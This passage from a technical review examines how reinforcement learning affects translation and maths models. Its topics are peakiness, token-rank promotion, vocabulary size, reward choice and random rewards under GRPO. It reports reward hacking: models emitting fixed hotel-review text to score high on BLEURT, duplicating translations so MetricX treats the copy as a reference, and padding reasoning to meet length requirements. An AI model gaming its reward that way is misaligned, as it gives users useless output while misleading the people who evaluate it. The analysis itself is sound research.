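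Later work by members of the 2019 group also produced gains without greater peakiness. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, combined MRT with a supervised loss to train models that translate into English. With an ordinary vocabulary, BLEU rose by 0.60 points for German and by about 0.2 for Czech, Russian and Turkish. A normalised measure of entropy rose from 0.258 to 0.264, so the model became, if anything, slightly less peaked. However, the supervised loss included label smoothing, which may have kept the entropy up, and the experiments did not include a run with a constant reward.

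Yehudai and colleagues nevertheless repeat the suggestion that such gains may come from changes in the shape of the distribution, and they do not cite Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply. They attribute the small gains to the size of the vocabulary, because a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens rarely samples a good word to which it assigns a low probability, and so rarely receives a reward for it.

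## Whether reinforcement learning can promote words the model ranked low

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. Suppose the best word after "the committee will" is "deliberate", and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. The model will rarely sample "deliberate", so training will rarely reward it, even though it would get a higher reward than "vote". Supervised training avoids this problem because it directly raises the probability of the reference word, however unlikely that word was.

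Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is likely to improve a translation model only where the model is already nearly right. Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied that more exploration, meaning more varied sampling, can move low-ranked words up. They thought the prospects for training on human preferences would be "quite dire" if models were limited to what they had learned in pretraining.

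### How often training samples an unlikely word

The chance that a token with a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in $n$ samples is $1 - 0.999^n$. According to Choshen and colleagues, researchers usually draw between 1 and 20 samples at a time and train for between 1 and 100 epochs. If every epoch returned to the same position in the same sentence, the chances would be:

| Samples per visit | Visits | Total samples | Chance of sampling the token at least once |
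|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 3% |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 45% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 86% |

Even in the last row, the token would appear only about twice on average, and real training usually includes far fewer chances to sample it. In the 2019 translation experiments, each epoch used 5,000 sentences drawn from several million, and training lasted about 30 epochs, covering roughly 4% of the sentences. The chance of sampling "deliberate" at this position during training is therefore about 1 in 26,000. The chance is lower still if the model has to begin the sentence with the same words.

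The model often samples unlikely words because there are so many of them, but it seldom samples a particular one at a particular position. Whether training can promote low-ranked words therefore depends heavily on whether a reward in one sentence changes the model's word probabilities in others.

### Simulations at a single position

Choshen and colleagues tested the easier case, in which training returns to the same position repeatedly. They used the minimal model from their one-step simulation, with one adjustable score per token, but now designated one token as the best. Sampling that token earned a reward of 2, sampling any other token among the ten initially most probable earned 1, and sampling anything else earned 0. They ran REINFORCE on 100 starting distributions taken from a real translation model.

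The best token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started out ranked second. If it started out third or fourth, it gained some probability but did not overtake the top token. From lower ranks, its probability hardly increased even after a million steps. These results came despite a high learning rate and noise-free rewards.

The slow progress follows from the average REINFORCE update. For a token with probability $p_i$ and reward $r_i$, the average change in its score is

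$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{r}$ the model's current average reward. A rare token moves slowly because its own probability multiplies the change. Suppose the mode has a probability of 0.5, the best token 0.02, and the tokens that earn nothing 0.1 in total. The average reward is then 0.92. The mode's score rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, and the best token's in proportion to 0.02 × 1.08 = 0.022. The mode therefore pulls further ahead at first, although its reward is only half as large. With these rewards, it starts to fall only when the best token has more probability than all the unrewarded tokens combined.

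*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions in which training follows the exact gradient, so the result doesn't depend on sampling luck. The worst action starts with a probability of 0.94. If the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the model gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, the model first shifts towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

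Sampling makes this worse. In the translation simulation, the distribution became noticeably more peaked within a few hundred steps, usually before the rewards had much visible effect. By 100,000 steps, entropy had fallen from 3 to about 0.001, so each run had practically settled on one token and would almost never sample another. Because the results are averages over 100 such runs, an average probability of 0.2 for the best token means that about 20 runs settled on it. Some runs probably did promote a best token from third place, even though the average shows a failure.

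The simulation makes learning easier than in real training in some ways and harder in others. Choshen and colleagues calculated its million steps by multiplying 30 epochs by 100,000 sampled tokens, then by one-third, the share of positions where the model's first choice is not the reference token. Real training spreads those million samples over different positions, while the simulation uses them all on one. But the simulated model cannot learn from other sentences, and the reported runs used no baseline, although centred rewards made the model learn faster.

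They found much the same when they repeated the simulation with minimum risk training (MRT), using 20 samples per step and the usual exponent of 0.005. After 50,000 steps, MRT had moved the best token from second place to first, but it did poorly when the token began in third place or lower. They do not give the learning rate for these runs. If it was the same as for REINFORCE, the small exponent made the average update about 200 times smaller, so the lower-ranked tokens may simply have needed more steps.

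### Ranks before and after training

In real translations, Choshen and colleagues' pretrained model ranked the reference token first at about two-thirds of positions. At about half of the rest, it ranked the token fourth or lower. If the simulation is a good guide, reinforcement learning therefore could not have moved the reference token to first place at about one position in six. The model's top choice at these positions was not always a mistake, though, since the reference is only one of several good translations.

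After training with the BLEU reward, more reference tokens ranked first and fewer ranked second. The rest of the top ten showed little consistent change. Some tokens may have risen from below rank 1,000 to between ranks 10 and 1,000, but their probabilities were still far too low to affect the output. These results agree well with the simulation. However, training with a constant reward changed the ranks in a similar way, so the movement from second place to first is not evidence that the model learned from its rewards.

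Kiegeland and Kreutzer made the same kind of count for their in-domain models, using several versions of policy gradient. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 moved more reference tokens out of the lowest rank they counted, and so did subtracting a baseline. They attributed the baseline's effect to negative rewards. They concluded that low-ranked words can rise and that policy gradient doesn't prevent this in principle.

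A word can leave the lowest rank and still be far from the first, however. A temperature of 1.2 raises a probability of 0.001 to at most 0.0032, so an unlikely word becomes only about three times as likely to be sampled. The higher temperature also raised the average probability of the reference token by less than ordinary sampling did (0.060 compared with 0.076), and the BLEU score was slightly lower. Subtracting a baseline raised that probability by 0.083, so it seems a more useful way to promote good words than sampling more widely, at least on familiar text.

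Kiegeland and Kreutzer counted ranks only on this familiar text. The better greedy scores in the cross-domain experiments do not show how low the model had ranked its new first choices before reinforcement learning. The model was less certain on the new text, so it would have sampled lower-ranked words more often.

### A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens

Yehudai and colleagues blamed the small gains in translation on the size of the vocabulary. They point out that video games, where reinforcement learning works well, offer only a few actions at each step. To test this, they trained pairs of models, one with an ordinary vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 English tokens and the other with only 1,000. They then trained both with the same mixture of MRT and supervised loss.

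| Source language | Ordinary vocabulary: BLEU before | After | Gain | Small vocabulary: BLEU before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 | 25.67 | +0.60 | 21.83 | 23.23 | +1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16 | 15.33 | +0.17 | 13.79 | 14.62 | +0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67 | 16.90 | +0.23 | 14.63 | 15.73 | +1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76 | 12.98 | +0.22 | 10.37 | 11.96 | +1.59 |

The small vocabulary increased the gain in every language, by two to seven times. But it also made the starting model worse, and reinforcement learning recovered only 43% to 67% of that loss. So in all four languages, the small-vocabulary model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the ordinary model had before it. The experiment still helps explain what limits the method.

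The larger gains could also come from the weaker starting point. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) applied GRPO to an existing model that translates between 200 languages, and tested 13 of them. The gains tended to be largest where the model had been weakest. Traditional Chinese, with the lowest starting score, gained up to 5.03 points on chrF++, a score based mainly on shared character sequences, while Arabic started high and gained 0.10. The vocabulary was the same for every language, so its size cannot explain the differences. Swahili is an exception to the pattern, since it had the highest starting score and still gained about two points. The pattern also does not hold within the results of Yehudai and colleagues, where the ordinary German model started highest and gained most.

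A small vocabulary also doesn't necessarily make good words easier to find. With only 1,000 tokens, the model has to build "deliberate" from several pieces. If there are three pieces, each with a probability of 0.1, the whole word still has a probability of 0.001. A small vocabulary may instead help because the same pieces occur in many other words, so each token appears in far more samples and is rewarded far more often.

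Yehudai and colleagues compared the reference token's rank before and after training in 700,000 cases to see which tokens had moved. With the small vocabulary, the share of reference tokens fell at 83 of the first 100 ranks, as expected if tokens throughout the list had moved up. With the ordinary vocabulary, it fell at only 2 of those ranks, which is close to the 2019 finding. The comparison somewhat favours the small vocabulary, because its first 100 ranks cover a tenth of all its tokens, while the ordinary vocabulary's cover less than 1%.

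The reward may not have caused all of this movement. The eight translations used in each MRT update came from beam search, which seldom includes unlikely words. The supervised loss, which has a 30% weight in the objective, raises the probability of the reference token however low the model ranks it. The missing constant-reward control would have shown how much of the movement came from this loss, because MRT with a constant reward trains on the supervised loss alone.

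They tried each part of the objective separately for German and found the mixture better than either, but they give no scores. They add that reinforcement learning alone also helped the small-vocabulary model more, but the value they give for that setting means supervised loss alone in their formula. If the value is wrong and the description is right, the result supports their explanation.

The entropy figures do not rule out peakiness either. Normalised entropy fell from 0.300 to 0.269 with the small vocabulary but rose slightly with the ordinary one, so the model with the larger gains became more peaked.

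### Frozen word vectors from BERT

The same study tried another way to help the model learn about words it seldom samples. The last layer of a translation model holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. The model summarises the sentence so far in another vector, and a token's score depends on how well its vector matches that summary. If two tokens have similar vectors, rewarding one changes the summary in a way that also raises the other's score. A low-ranked word's score could therefore rise when a related word is rewarded, even if the model never samples the low-ranked word.

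Yehudai and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with ten actions, each copied 400 times. A network learned faster if all copies of an action started with the same vector, and faster still if those vectors stayed fixed during training. When the vectors were random and fixed, the network did not learn.

For translation, they took the vectors from BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of text, and froze them during supervised training. In some runs, they also kept the vectors frozen during reinforcement learning.

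| Training | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary vectors | 22.38 | 15.81 | 17.31 | 12.60 | 17.03 |
| … then reinforcement learning | 23.19 | 15.81 | 17.31 | 12.66 | 17.24 |
| … with vectors frozen at this stage | 23.14 | 16.04 | 17.78 | 13.18 | 17.54 |
| Supervised, BERT vectors | 23.46 | 16.59 | 18.14 | 14.15 | 18.09 |
| … then reinforcement learning | 24.44 | 17.04 | 18.68 | 14.37 | 18.63 |
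| … with vectors frozen at this stage | 24.71 | 17.37 | 18.30 | 14.55 | 18.73 |

The reported improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning is 1.5 BLEU points, from 17.24 to 18.73. Most of this came from supervised training with BERT vectors, which added 1.06 points before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning itself added 0.65 points with frozen BERT vectors and 0.22 with ordinary ones, so the BERT vectors increased its effect by 0.43 points on average. For Russian, keeping the vectors frozen during reinforcement learning reduced the gain.

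The ordinary runs for Czech and Russian ended with exactly their starting scores on both BLEU and a measure of meaning. The stopping rule probably returned the pretrained model, as seems to have happened with some of the 2021 runs.

Two professional translators rated outputs from 0 to 100 for how well they conveyed the content of the reference. In all four languages, the model with frozen BERT vectors had a higher average rating than the one with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the overall difference was statistically significant. This is better evidence of improved translations than most earlier studies offered. However, the translators did not rate the BERT model's outputs from before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear from the ratings which stage produced the improvement.

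The rank counts again showed more movement from lower places with frozen BERT vectors than with ordinary ones, but it is not clear that the intended mechanism was responsible. Yehudai and colleagues found that BERT's vectors were clearly more similar for two forms of one word, such as "box" and "boxes", than for random word pairs, but hardly more similar for synonyms such as "luckily" and "fortunately". A reward for "decide" might therefore have helped "decides", but it probably did little for "determine".

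### What a reward can do within these limits

The results of the three translation studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. With ordinary settings, reinforcement learning mostly reorders the top few candidates. Lower-ranked words move up more in runs with a baseline, a smaller vocabulary or better word vectors. None of the studies shows a reward moving many words from far down the list to first place without a supervised loss.

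An experiment with small language models separates two limits that are hard to distinguish in translation: how many samples are drawn and how well what the model has learned carries over. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on games in which a familiar tool usually works, but switching to another tool is better after it has failed twice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 such decisions, none of 90 GRPO runs learned it, and training made it rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as many attempts.

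Runs usually learned to switch tools for all nine obstacles in the test or for none. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from other obstacles. So a model can learn to favour an action it has never sampled in that situation. The games share a much simpler pattern than sentences do, and it is uncertain how far word choices learned in some sentences carry over to others in translation.

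Translation researchers still have to work around the lack of variety in samples. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, reports that low entropy after supervised training made standard GRPO difficult to use. The developers moved to 64 samples per group and a variant called DAPO, which gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability. Another approach is to make the right words likely before training starts. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues do this by putting dictionary entries and example sentences in the prompt. One model improved from 0.18 to 0.27 on five languages absent from its training, measured in chrF, which is similar to chrF++ but reported here on a scale from 0 to 1.

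The reward can still matter when exploration is limited. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Where its probabilities had changed substantially, over 80% of the trained model's first choices had been among the original model's top three, and only about 5% had originally had a probability below 0.01. These figures are for DAPO, and with a more conservative method the new choices were even closer to the old ones. Yet when the original model wrote the solutions and the conservatively trained model supplied fewer than 4% of the tokens, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model's.

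Small changes of rank can matter in translation too. In the earlier BLEU example, replacing "this" with "the" raises the sentence's score from 59.5 to 100, and "the" would probably have been the model's second choice. Training that only swapped the model's top two candidates at a few positions could easily produce a gain of 0.4 points over a whole test set.

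## Whether models trained on different rewards learn different things

Even if reinforcement learning mostly reorders a few likely candidate translations, the reward should determine which of them move up. Researchers can check this by training copies of one model on different rewards. If the models learn from their rewards, each copy should improve most on its own reward and pick up that reward's faults. Changing the reward should make little difference if the gains come from sharper probabilities or extra training.

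This test is not very informative when the rewards are similar. Scores based on word overlap tend to rank the translations of a sentence in much the same order, so models trained on them should end up alike even if each has learned from its reward. This may partly explain why Choshen and colleagues got almost the same BLEU score with several reward functions in 2019. Other studies have used rewards that differ much more from BLEU.

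### Rewarding similarity of meaning

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, compared BLEU with SimiLe, a reward they designed to measure similarity of meaning. A separate model, trained on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases, represents each sentence as the average of the vectors for its word pieces. A score called SIM is the cosine of the angle between the translation's vector and the reference's. SimiLe multiplies SIM by a penalty for translations that differ in length from the reference. SimiLe therefore gives partial credit for a good synonym, while BLEU often gives none.

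They pretrained small convolutional models to translate four languages into English, then fine-tuned them with a mixture of minimum risk training (MRT) and supervised loss. The table shows the change from the supervised model.

| Source language | BLEU after training on BLEU | BLEU after training on SimiLe | SIM after training on BLEU | SIM after training on SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.40 | +1.04 | +0.09 | +1.33 |
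| Czech | +0.36 | +0.58 | +0.32 | +1.34 |
| Russian | +0.05 | +0.52 | +0.16 | +1.56 |
| Turkish | +0.63 | +1.00 | +0.56 | +1.79 |

Training on SimiLe raised SIM about five times as much as training on BLEU did, so the reward clearly affected what the models learned. But training on SimiLe also raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did, in all four languages. Wieting and colleagues think this is because BLEU distinguishes less finely between candidate translations. They compared pairs of candidates for the same German sentence and found that about 15% of the pairs had identical BLEU scores, which gives MRT no signal about which candidate is better, while only 1% had identical SimiLe scores.

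The two rewards also improved accuracy on different kinds of words. Compared with models trained on BLEU, those trained on SimiLe were more accurate on numbers, by 1.5 points on average, and on nouns and names, by about 0.6. There was almost no difference on determiners such as "the". This fits how SimiLe works, because words that carry more meaning tend to have larger vectors, which count for more when SimiLe averages them.

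In early tests with SIM alone, models learned to write long sentences that repeated words, so SimiLe includes a length penalty. Repetition was still a problem in the SimiLe model's translations from Turkish. Translators rated 200 outputs per language from 0 to 5, and gave the Turkish model trained on SimiLe 0.78, compared with 0.98 for the supervised model and 1.03 for the one trained on BLEU. Yet Turkish had the largest rise in SIM, and its BLEU score rose by a full point. In the other three languages, the SimiLe models had the highest ratings, although only the Russian one was significantly better than its supervised starting point.

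### Six rewards with one algorithm

*MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022) used an algorithm that samples 12 translations of each sentence at a range of temperatures and standardises their rewards within the group, as GRPO does. The algorithm gives less weight to translations that are much more or much less probable than the group's median, which slows the loss of variety during training.

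With BLEU as the reward and greedy decoding, MAD raised average BLEU over nine translation tasks from 25.9 to 27.8. MRT reached 26.8, and REINFORCE with a running-average baseline ended at 25.8. Donato and colleagues found that most of MAD's advantage came from standardising rewards within each sentence. When they standardised over a whole batch instead, nearly all translations of a hard sentence received negative rewards, whatever their relative quality. The reward function was the same in both cases, so the gain depended on how well training distinguished good from bad translations of the same sentence, which suggests that the content of the reward mattered.

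They then trained a German–English model with MAD on six rewards in turn. Five measure how much the output's words or characters overlap with the reference's. The sixth, BLEURT, is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Lower TER scores are better.

| Reward | BLEU | GLEU | chrF | TER | Token F1 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.1 | 30.0 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 55.9 | 58.6 |
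| GLEU | 32.2 | 30.5 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| chrF | 32.0 | 30.0 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| TER | 32.2 | 30.0 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| Token F1 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| BLEURT | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 62.3 |

Every model except the one trained on BLEU outscored the others on its own reward. However, the version kept from each run was the one that did best on that reward in validation, and this choice alone could give a model a small lead on its own metric. It might explain the leads among the overlap scores, which are between 0.1 and 0.7 points. It is much less likely to explain the BLEURT result, where the lead is 2.8 points and BLEU fell.

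The starting model probably scored 30.1 BLEU, its greedy score in the main experiments. If so, the five overlap rewards each raised BLEU by about two points. These gains could depend on what the five rewards have in common, so their similarity doesn't show that the reward contributed little. The experiments did not include a constant reward, because MAD, like GRPO, would learn nothing from one. They did not include random rewards either.

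### Outputs that fool a learned metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used MRT to look for weaknesses in the metrics. They took Transformers trained for six translation directions and fine-tuned them on one metric at a time, keeping the version that scored highest on that metric. The table shows the results for English–German. BERTScore compares words using a language model's internal vectors, and BARTScore is based on the probability another model assigns to the text. COMET and UniTE, like BLEURT, are trained on human ratings.

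| Reward | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE | −32% | −12% | −0.4% | +3% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative. BARTScore itself improved by 92% when it was the reward.

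For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced one of two almost identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff instead of a translation. BLEURT scores this text 0.90 when the reference is the single letter "a" and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." A German–English model trained on BARTScore often only repeated the word "Mallorca!"

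These faults depended on the metric and the language. For translation into English, training on BLEURT also improved COMET and UniTE scores. For English–German, using the average of BLEURT and either BERTScore or COMET as the reward prevented the collapse, and the model again produced a distinct translation for nearly every test sentence.

### Why exploiting a metric shows that a model learned from it

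BLEURT rose by 15% while every other metric fell, which is strong evidence that the model learned from the reward. A collapse with some other cause would almost certainly have lowered BLEURT too, and training was very unlikely to settle on a text that raised only BLEURT unless the updates carried information about that metric. The collapse alone would not be evidence of this, because training on its own samples can make a model repetitive under any reward. A collapsed model might well fall back on sentences that were common in its training data, and Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in their training data.

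The same example shows why a higher reward does not prove that translation improved, since a hotel review is useless to someone who wanted a news story translated. Researchers need human ratings or a metric that was not part of the reward to tell whether the translations got better.

But a gain on an outside metric does not show what caused it, because sharper probabilities or training on new text could produce a gain under any reward. Cases where a model's translations got worse are therefore often the clearest evidence that it learned from its reward.

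### Language models rewarded without references

By 2025, many researchers were using GRPO to train large language models to translate, with learned metrics or other language models providing the rewards. Some of these rewards need only the source sentence and the output, so training can use untranslated text. They also have weaknesses that a word-overlap score does not.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on scores from MetricX, a metric that can be used with or without a reference translation. Without a reference, MetricX scores do not reflect whether the output is in the requested language. They then added a language check to the reward, and finally a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match, which penalises omissions and additions. They call the full method WALAR. The results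 are averages over 1,414 language directions. SpBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and xCOMET is a learned metric that was not part of the reward, set here to its minimum for outputs in the wrong language.

| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 13.0 | 71.9 |
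| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 19.5 | 71.3 |

Each change to the reward altered the corresponding behaviour. As Liu and colleagues raised the weight on word matching from 0 to 20, spBLEU on validation data rose steadily from 12.9 to 19.7, while the MetricX score got worse. At 25, all the scores were worse than at 20. The trade-off between spBLEU and MetricX is hard to explain unless the model was learning from the reward.

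A much smaller model in their early experiments exploited a stranger weakness in MetricX, which accepts a reference as extra text after the translation. The model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX then treated the second copy as a reference and gave the first a high score. This habit has no obvious explanation except that MetricX rewards it.

The full WALAR reward also improved translation by other measures. Ratings by Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Human judges preferred the trained model in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese comparisons and the original in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Supervised training on the best of 32 sampled translations, chosen with the same reward, achieved 70% of the gain in spBLEU. The main experiments include neither a random reward nor supervised training on randomly chosen samples, so part of the improvement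 could have come from training on the model's own output.

### A judge's taste in style

In *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025) trained DeepTrans, a model that reasons in writing before it translates literary English into Chinese. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each translation from 0 to 100 and also scored the reasoning.

Halfway through training, DeepTrans was translating into a classical Chinese literary style, using terms rare in modern Chinese. Its scores on CometKiwi, a learned metric outside the reward, had dropped, from 81.7 to 57.6 on one sentence from an O. Henry story. But GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, rated the translations higher than those from before reinforcement learning. By the end of training, the style had mostly disappeared and the CometKiwi scores had recovered.

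When Wang and colleagues reduced the translation score to a three-point scale, the style grew stronger instead, until the output resembled ancient poetry. They suggest that the scale was too coarse to reflect small improvements, so the reward did not push the model away from a style that already scored well. Unless the difference was due to chance, the scale of the score determined which style the model ended up with.

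The model's reasoning depended just as closely on the reward. When the reward did not score its reasoning, the model soon stopped reasoning. Required to write a minimum length, it padded its reasoning with stock remarks about understanding the sentence and translating it accurately.

DeepTrans scored 75.4 in GPT-4o's ratings, up from 66.2 for the original language model, and 71.8 on CometKiwi, up from 70.4. The GPT-4o ratings used the same instructions as the translation reward. Both gains include the effect of supervised training on 4,000 examples before reinforcement learning. None of the reported comparisons used a constant or random reward.

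Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on xCOMET, scores from DeepSeek-V3 and a reward for translating key terms correctly. The outputs became repetitive late in training, so the developers added a penalty for repetition. Repetition is weaker evidence than the doubled translations or the classical style, because models can become repetitive whatever the reward.

The main results compare finished systems, so they do not show how much reinforcement learning contributed, and they include no model trained on an uninformative reward. On translation between Mandarin and four minority languages, the model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on xCOMET (0.608 to 0.581) but lower on CometKiwi (0.416 to 0.542). Training on xCOMET could have caused this disagreement, but CometKiwi may also be unreliable for languages such as Tibetan and Uyghur. On a more standard test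 set, the model led on both metrics.

Tencent later replaced this reward with a language model's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency, cultural fit and readability. According to Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the new model scored higher than the old one of the same size on both metrics in every test. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it gives no sign that dropping xCOMET as the target lowered xCOMET scores.

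### Gains outside the reward

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained the 200-language model NLLB with a reward that averaged CometKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how similar two sentences in different languages are in meaning. They evaluated it mainly on chrF++, which was not part of the reward. The smaller of their two models improved on chrF++ in all 13 languages and on COMET-22, another learned metric, in 10.

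In 50 blind comparisons for Traditional Chinese, the language with the largest gain, people preferred the trained model's translations 68% of the time and the original model's 8%. They had no clear preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish. The Chinese result is good evidence that translation improved, but weaker evidence that the reward caused the improvement, because the main experiments did not include a random reward.

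In Yoruba, the larger model's chrF++ score barely rose and its COMET-22 score fell slightly. The paper interprets this as possible exploitation of the reward, but the changes are small enough to be noise.

The Tibetan model collapsed for nearly the opposite reason to the model trained on BLEURT, which had overfitted to a flawed metric. In a longer run, the Tibetan model's chrF++ score fell from a starting value above 20 to below 2. The paper attributes this to the sampled translations earning almost identical rewards, which left the model almost nothing to learn from. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so it turned tiny differences into large updates.

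### What changing the reward cannot measure

Reward-specific faults do not rule out a general gain that has nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the change in metric $m$ after training on reward $r$ is the sum of a general effect of training and an effect of the reward:

$$G(r, m) = c(m) + s(r, m)$$

Comparing two rewards removes the general effect:

$$G(r_1, m) - G(r_2, m) = s(r_1, m) - s(r_2, m)$$

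In the experiment by Donato and colleagues, the model trained on BLEU scored 2.6 BLEU points higher than the model trained on BLEURT. This gap would be the same whether training in general had raised both models' scores by half a point or not at all, so it doesn't show how large that general effect was. The general effect and the effect of the reward may not simply add up in practice, but the gap still doesn't measure the general effect.

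An effect common to all rewards can still depend on them. Donato and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring sample at the start of training was usually the greedy translation. Any sensible reward would then raise the probability of the words the model already ranked first. The gain would look much the same under each reward, but it would still depend on the reward being informative.

A run with little or no gain can show roughly how large the general effect could be. In the English–German and English–Chinese experiments by Yan and colleagues, training on BLEU never raised BLEU above its starting value. In the Russian experiment by Wieting and colleagues, it added 0.05 points. Unless rewarding BLEU lowered BLEU, the general effect in these runs was close to zero, and most of the 0.52 points that SimiLe added in Russian must have come from the reward.

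These limits come from MRT and do not carry over to the version of REINFORCE that Choshen and colleagues used, which has no baseline and so keeps the constant part of the reward. None of the later studies tried rewards as different as BLEU and BLEURT with that version.

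## Random rewards in language models trained to solve mathematics

An uninformative reward produced a much larger gain in mathematics than it had in translation. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba language model specialised for mathematics, rewarding its solutions at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

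Other researchers soon offered rival explanations, including the training algorithm, memorised test questions and a badly measured starting score. Some of these could also apply to translation.

### Five rewards and several models

For each training problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and each earned a reward of 0 or 1. Training ran for 300 steps on a separate collection of problems, and the runs differed mainly in the rule for giving the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

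| Which solutions earned a reward of 1 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | +29.1 |
| Those with the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| The same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong | +24.1 |
| Each solution with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| Those that put an answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

Random rewards did not help most other models. Models from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 family improved little or got worse with random rewards, although some improved clearly with correct ones.

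The gain also depended on the test. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a harder competition for American high-school students, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the models' release, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

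### Why the reward was random instead of constant

A constant reward like the one Choshen and colleagues used has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. Shao and colleagues checked this by giving every solution a reward of 0, and the model did not change.

Random rewards differ within a group, so they change the model. If 8 of the 16 solutions happen to receive a reward, GRPO gives those 8 a value of +1 and the others −1, whatever they contain. The update makes the rewarded 8 more probable and the others less probable. Because the rewards are random, the updates cancel on average if nothing else interferes.

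This rules out the simplest explanation, that most of the rewarded solutions were correct, because most of the penalised solutions would then have been correct too.

Changing the probability of a reward from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 affected how quickly accuracy rose, but it eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at each setting. The gain evidently does not need much feedback, since at 0.001 fewer than 2% of groups contain a rewarded solution, which means only about one problem in a batch of 64 affects the model.

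The two controls test different things, because the constant reward used in 2019 reinforced everything the model sampled, while GRPO's random reward reinforces some samples and discourages others.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. GRPO uses each batch of solutions for several updates, eight in their main runs. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the solutions. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. For a solution with value $\hat{A}$, each token contributes

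$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

to the objective, where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive value no longer pushes it up, but a negative value still pushes it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only the upward push remains.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel while the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, one of them is missing. The average push on the token's probability is then proportional to

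$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number that depends on the spread of the rewards. Clipping thus pulls tokens back towards their earlier probabilities.

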